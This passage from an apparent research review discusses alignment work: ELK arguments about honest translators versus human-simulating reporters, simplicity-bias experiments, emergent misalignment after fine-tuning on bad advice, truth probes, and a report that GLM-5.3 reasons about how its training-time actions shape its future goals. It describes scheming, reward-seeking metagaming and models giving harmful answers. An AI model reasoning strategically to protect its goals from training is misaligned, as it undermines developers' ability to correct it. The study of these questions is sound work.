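Suppose the predictor has 1,000 million gates, 50 million of them in its model of humans. Suppose also that the simulator has 200 million gates and the translator has 1,100 million. On size alone, the simulator is preferred by a wide margin. The extra term raises the simulator's score to 200 + 1,000 − 50, or 1,150 million, which is more than the translator's 1,100 million, so the translator is preferred. If the translator needs 2,000 million gates, the simulator is still preferred.

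Spot checks don't help the simulator. Checking one gate adds at least one gate to the simulator and saves at most one in M_R. The simulator could gain only by verifying a large part of the predictor from a small part. Hubinger considers this hard but can't rule it out.

The Game of Life is also less of a problem for the improved prior. The rules are short, but a circuit needs separate gates for every cell at every step. At ten gates per cell, a million cells and a thousand steps take 10 billion gates, so the predictor is large and the extra term helps the translator a lot. The prior still fails if the translator is much larger than the predictor. Hubinger thinks this is less likely with circuits than with programs, but gives no argument for it. There is also no efficient way to find the smallest alternative predictor, which a real training process would have to do for each reporter it considered.

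### How long does a translator have to be?

Most of these counterexamples depend on a translator that can be arbitrarily long or slow. In a later discussion, Christiano doubted that the translator could be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. Suppose a predictor counts as knowing a fact only if its behaviour depends on the fact in a way that improves its predictions. Then there is some hope that the translator needn't be much more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus a term that depends only on the human's model.

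In the Game of Life example with 10,000 cells per object, this would limit the translator to about 11,500 bits, plus a constant. That is 1,000 bits for the predictor and about 10,500 for the human's model. The simulator's lead would shrink from 190,000 bits to around 1,000. Under the universal prior, a lead of 1,000 bits is still overwhelming, but other penalties might now be large enough to cancel it. The penalty on working with many predictors is up to about 1,000 bits, although the simulator's spot checks could reduce that.

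Another proposal says that a predictor knows a fact only if a short and fast program can read the fact from the predictor's computation. The program's score under Levin's speed penalty must be below a fixed threshold. This guarantees a short translator for everything the predictor knows, but someone would still have to show that a predictor can't use a fact in a dangerous plan without knowing it in this sense.

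The simulator's length may not be fixed either. A reader pointed out that the simulator has to imitate people who have learned as much as they can from AI assistants. A larger budget for the predictor also means a larger budget for the assistants, so the simulated human becomes more complex. If this adds 25 bits to the simulator for each additional cell in the Game of Life example, the translator stays shorter at every size.

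Christiano agreed that something like this could happen, but he thought there might be a limit on the complexity of what people can learn through science. He also expected the assistants to share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case the simulator might not need many extra parameters.

A predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of humans, which a reporter can reuse, so the comparison should be between the conditional complexity of each reporter given the predictor. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an early version of the example, assumes that the AI has already learned both models of the world. The simulator then needs very few additional bits. If it needs only 200, it is shorter than the translator in the table for objects of any size.

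But the predictor may share human concepts. Suppose it already has a variable for each of the 20 kinds of object. If each pointer takes 20 bits, the pointers add up to 400 bits, and the two reporters differ by a few hundred bits at most. Even a modest change of description language could reverse a gap that small. Christiano and colleagues think language models may mostly use human concepts, or may do much of their thinking in quite alien ways. Experiments that probe models' internal states for human concepts are therefore more relevant here than any estimate of length from scratch.

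### What a counterexample establishes

ARC's research method is a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a world in which it fails. The breaker's world has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to be likely. If the builder can't find a flaw in that world, ARC rejects the strategy. ARC is this strict because a method that works on today's models might stop working soon after AI surpasses human abilities, leaving little time to replace it.

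In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano writes, "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible", and says he is not estimating how probable they are. The rules for ARC's contest, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, list features that a difficult world may have. For example, the translation can be as complex as the breaker likes, and the predictor can be enormous but have a description shorter than the human's model. The rules state that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

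The length argument therefore shows that penalising long reporters can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that training will usually produce a human simulator. To support that claim, we would need to estimate both reporters' lengths given a real predictor and how strongly training favours the shorter one, and nobody has measured either.

However, Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would produce the translator, because the predictor already has to understand the scene and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They also say that a reporter typically seems to be much less complex than its predictor. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

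If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if even one reported tampering. As with consensus sampling, a shared bias could make all the reporters fail to report it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to a method that doesn't depend on which reporter is shorter. *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes finding the reason for particular correlations in a model's output, then using it to locate the structure inside the model that produces those correlations. Its example is the glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the game's grid.

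## Experiments on which of several fitting rules a network learns

Researchers can test whether description length predicts what a network learns by training it on data that several rules fit, then checking which rule it follows on new cases. For this to be a test, they must measure the rules' lengths before seeing the result. If they instead conclude that a rule was the simplest because the network learned it, they are relying on what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, and no result could prove them wrong.

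### Shape, colour and watermark

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measured the lengths first. They trained small networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The images came from two groups and contained up to three clues to the right label:

- The *shape* of the digit gives the label, except where the researchers flipped labels at random.
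- The *colour* is red for high digits and green for low ones in one group, and the reverse in the other. If one group is larger, colour alone is right more than half the time.
- The *watermark* is a column of 32 on-or-off pixels at the edge of the image, drawn from a separate bank of patterns for each group. A network that memorises the patterns knows which group an image belongs to, and can then work out the label from the colour.

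The prediction comes from the two-part rule of MDL. If a rule takes L bits to describe and leaves an average of h bits of correction for each label, its total for N images is L + Nh. Like the cubic curve in the earlier example, a longer and more accurate rule eventually overtakes a shorter one. It does so when N reaches

(L of the longer rule − L of the shorter rule) / (h of the shorter rule − h of the longer rule)

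In one experiment, colour matched the label in 75 per cent of the images and shape matched it in all of them. Correcting the errors of a rule that is right 75 per cent of the time takes about 0.81 bits per label. If the shape rule were 1,000 bits longer than the colour rule, it would give the shorter total description once there were more than about 1,230 images. If colour were right 90 per cent of the time, that threshold would be about 2,130 images.

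In another experiment, the two groups were the same size, so colour alone was useless. Shape gave the correct answer 85 per cent of the time, and each bank held 50 watermarks. MDL predicts that a network will use shape until it has enough images to make memorising all 100 watermarks worthwhile.

Nobody can measure a rule's length directly from a network, so Marty and colleagues used prequential coding. They shuffled all the clues but one, so that only that clue carried information, and trained fresh networks on larger and larger sets of these images. A rule's length is the total extra loss on new labels before the network reaches its final accuracy. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per label to zero over 2,000 images, the rule's length is 1,000 bits. By this measure, a rule is short if the network learns it from few examples.

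The researchers then trained networks on the full images. To find which clue a network used, they shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. Networks switched from colour to shape in the first experiment and from shape to watermark in the second, at close to the predicted numbers of images. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch, and a less reliable colour clue brought it forward. The main difference from the predictions was that the networks used a mixture of both clues for a while, whereas an ideal compressor drops one abruptly.

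This is good evidence that a length measured in advance can predict which rule a network learns. However, the experiment measured length by how quickly the same kind of network learns each rule on its own, so it doesn't show that the length of a Python program would predict anything. A parity function would probably count as long by this measure, although its program is very short. The clues were also unusually easy to separate, and the networks had only two hidden layers.

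In alignment arguments, the competing rules often fit the training data equally well. The denominator of the fraction is then zero, so no amount of similar data causes a switch, and the shorter rule always has the lower total. More data may even cause a network to switch to a worse rule. In the watermark experiment, the networks switched from a rule that worked in both groups to one that depended on memorised patterns and could fail in a new group. With enough mislabelled answers, a reporter might likewise switch to simulating the people who labelled them. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes prevent such a switch.

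Yang and colleagues study models that solve problems in steps, in a case where a shortcut fits the training data perfectly. An ordinary model reads everything it has written so far, while a recursive model starts each subproblem without the earlier text and passes back only the answer. If an earlier result happens to equal the final answer throughout training, the ordinary model can learn to copy it.

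Yang and colleagues prove that a learner which picks the shortest rule can solve every new problem of the training type but fail on a subproblem given by itself. In their experiments, the ordinary models' accuracy collapsed on solutions only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive models stayed accurate on much longer ones. The proof fixes the length of each rule in advance. The experiments compare accuracy, so the claim that the ordinary models failed because the shortcut was simpler is an interpretation. The recursive design avoids the problem even if the model still prefers short rules, because the model never sees the text it would otherwise copy.

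### Bad advice about medicine, or about everything

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A language model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow field often starts giving harmful answers in other fields too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time on questions outside their training field.

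If a model is trained only on bad medical advice, the rules "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine" both fit the data. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models learn the broad rule. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions.

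They first tried to produce a narrowly misaligned model by mixing good advice from other fields into the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. They had to cut the bad advice to a twelfth of the data to eliminate broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

The researchers got better results when they trained the model on bad medical advice while penalising its KL divergence from the original chat model on examples from other fields. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, a model could seem narrowly misaligned but become broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made.

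They produced pairs of broad and narrow models in three ways and compared the two models in each pair. Each method adds a small set of trainable numbers to one layer and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Comparison | Broadly misaligned model | Narrowly misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the bad medical advice, with the added weights at their best size | Lower | Higher |
| Size of the added weights at which the loss is lowest | Typically smaller | Typically larger |
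| Rise in loss when the researchers add noise to those weights | Slower | Faster |
| Divergence from the original model's answers | About twice as large | About half as large |
| Further training without the penalty | | Becomes broadly misaligned |

The size of the added weights is a rough measure of complexity, but Turner and colleagues measured it after training both models, so they explained a known result instead of predicting a new one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues that also found, using measures of efficiency and stability, that the general solution is much easier to reach.

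The comparison also doesn't isolate simplicity, because the broad model fits the training data better. In the free-energy formula from singular learning theory, a lower loss and a lower learning coefficient both make a solution more probable, so either could explain the outcome. One commenter suggested that the narrow model loses accuracy because it has to classify each question as medical or not. If it gives a medical question a 95 per cent probability of being medical, and therefore gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 where the broad model gives nearly 1, the extra loss is about 0.074 bits per answer, or 444 bits over 6,000 answers. Another commenter doubted this, because language models recognise medical questions very well and could treat doubtful ones as medical.

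The narrow model's higher loss may also result from how the researchers trained it. They trained it to satisfy a penalty as well as to fit the bad advice, so a different narrow solution might fit that advice better. Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative solutions by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. They found no schedule that gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This makes the broad solution look robust, although the runs may all have ended in the same region of weight space.

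### Why the broad rule is cheap

In the table, the broad rule changes the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow rule does. It is simpler only in the sense that a smaller weight change produces it. A plausible explanation is that pretraining has already given the model a concept of bad behaviour that covers many fields. Fine-tuning can produce the broad rule by strengthening this concept, whereas the narrow rule also needs a condition that restricts it to medicine. The relevant description length is therefore the conditional complexity of the rule given the pretrained model. A network with random weights has no such concept, so there is no reason to expect its medical errors to be linked to its political opinions.

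Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the model's state before fine-tuning matters. They recorded the pretrained model's activations for each test question and used them to predict how harmful its answers would be after fine-tuning. These predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. The pretrained model's own scores also correlated modestly with the scores after fine-tuning, at about 0.3 on average. Both predictors were available before fine-tuning, but neither measures the complexity of a rule. Models fine-tuned on different data also gave harmful answers to different questions, so the pretrained model doesn't fully determine which questions get harmful answers.

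How researchers create the data could also matter. GPT-4o wrote the bad medical advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful. One commenter argued that a model trained on this advice might learn that instruction more easily than a rule with a condition attached. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using chemistry answers that people wrote on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers also produced broad misalignment, so GPT-4o's instruction can't be the whole explanation. Surprisingly, the most upvoted answers produced some too, though less.

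Small changes to the training set-up can make the narrow rule easier to learn. *Flamingos, among other things, reduce emergent misalignment* reports an experiment with strange system prompts (instructions a model receives before a conversation). Models trained on harmful answers with these prompts misbehaved in the field covered by the training data or whenever the strange prompt was present, but they showed less misalignment elsewhere. The models probably learned to tie the bad behaviour to the prompt because it was a convenient cue. The author designed the experiment around a simple account of why emergent misalignment happens, but the evidence that one rule was easier to learn came from how the trained models behaved.

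The amount of data also matters. Turner and colleagues sometimes obtained narrow misalignment by training repeatedly on only a few examples. With their smallest adapter, this worked with up to about four examples, and five were sometimes enough to cause broad misalignment. The models trained this way gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

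These experiments suggest that a general rule can be simpler than a narrow one, but they don't show that general rules are always simpler, or that harmful rules are simpler than good ones. A commenter suggested that the same effect may explain why training models to be helpful, honest and harmless works so well. If a model already has a concept of a decent assistant, good examples in a few fields might strengthen it everywhere. None of these experiments tested whether the same is true of a long-term goal, as the simplicity argument for scheming requires.

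### Finding the truth in a model that answers wrongly

The direct translator and the human simulator also fit the same training answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) created a similar ambiguity in real models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, the error was to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high.

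Mallen and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of a model's activations to judge whether a statement is true. They trained each probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The easy questions represent those that people can check, while Bob's hard questions represent those that people can't check and that the model answers unreliably. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe can do well in training by tracking either.

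A probe's score is how often it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions. A probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87 on those questions. The best method for transferring from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79, which recovers about 75 per cent of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. When the questions changed from Alice's to Bob's without becoming harder, the best method recovered 89 per cent.

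Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to answer. A probe has the same number of weights at every layer, so counting weights can't explain this difference. Mallen and colleagues didn't measure how complex it is to track the truth or the output, so it would be circular to cite their results as evidence that the truth is simpler to find.

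They also tried a method that needs almost no labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. Such probes rarely switched to tracking the model's output, but they were less accurate overall than probes trained on trusted examples. They recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, and only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's.

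The experiment was probably easier than the real problem. The models learned about the world in pretraining, and the researchers added Bob's errors afterwards with small adapters. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76 to 69 per cent, averaged over all models except the largest. A system that has learned to predict human judgements throughout its training might represent the truth in a way that is harder to find.

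### Do truth probes work on harder questions?

More recent tests suggest that the answer depends on why the questions are hard. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on statements joined by "and", and somewhat less well on statements joined by "or". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes transferred well between simple factual tasks, but transfer to harder factual tasks stayed low whatever instructions the model received.

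Transfer may be low because the probe learned something that works only for simple statements, or because the model doesn't represent the answer to the hard question, in which case even a perfectly honest reporter couldn't report it. *Testing the Limits* has evidence that the second cause matters. A probe trained directly on one of the harder tasks scored nearly 1.0, but a probe trained on the next scored only about 0.8.

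A probe that transfers well may still track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model represents it as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives this warning about its own probes, which it tested on plausible falsehoods that people believed in earlier eras. The probes were trained on plain statements but still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format, with scores of 0.92 for one model and 0.99 for another.

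The same paper also trained a probe to separate what people in an era believed from what they did not. This probe's direction in the activations was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the model seems to represent the two properties separately, and a reporter could in principle distinguish truth from human belief. But each probe is a weighted sum of the same activations, so the two are equally long if we count their weights. A preference for short reporters might then give no reason to expect the honest one.

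All three papers measure success by accuracy on new statements. Anyone who concludes from this accuracy that truth is simple for the model is inferring complexity from the result without measuring it separately. The researchers also had to know the right answers to score the probes. Mallen and colleagues explain that they can't run the experiment on questions that defeat human experts, because they couldn't mark the answers. The hard questions in these tests are therefore substitutes for questions that people can't check, and success on them doesn't guarantee success on the real ones.

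### A model that reasons about its own training

A schemer needs to understand how its behaviour in training will affect its later goals. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a current language model, sometimes reasons about this without prompting. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, and noticed the behaviour while reading transcripts from standard tests of the model.

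In some transcripts, the model reasoned that developers might use its outputs for further training, so a misaligned action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account when deciding what to do, even though the test environments didn't mention training or future models. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning and worry that a schemer could use it to protect its goals.

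The observation is evidence about scheming because it shows that one of the requirements can arise without anyone trying to produce it. Someone who thought current models never reason this way should now give scheming a higher probability. But GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. In Hubinger's terms, it looks more like an internally or corrigibly aligned model than a deceptively aligned one, although the same reasoning could protect bad goals in another model.

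The observation doesn't validate the counting argument. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed from elaborate metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. Metagaming here means reasoning about the test or training process instead of just doing the task. OpenAI also observed elaborate metagaming by the end of reinforcement learning to improve a model's capabilities. For example, a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it will earn reward by following every instruction.

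If reinforcement learning teaches models to reason about training, we would expect to see such reasoning whether the goals that motivate scheming are common or rare. If the probability of seeing it is, say, 50 per cent in both cases, then seeing it doesn't change the odds between them, even though it raises our estimate of the probability of scheming itself. The transcripts also come from one model, and we can't infer the share of possible goals that would lead to scheming from the share of transcripts that contain update-aware reasoning. Højmark and Newman didn't measure the complexity of the model's goals, so the observation doesn't test the simplicity argument either.

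Researchers can study why such behaviour becomes common by tracking how it changes during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more frequent. These measurements could help researchers estimate how probable an average schemer is compared with an average non-schemer, which they cannot learn by counting goals.
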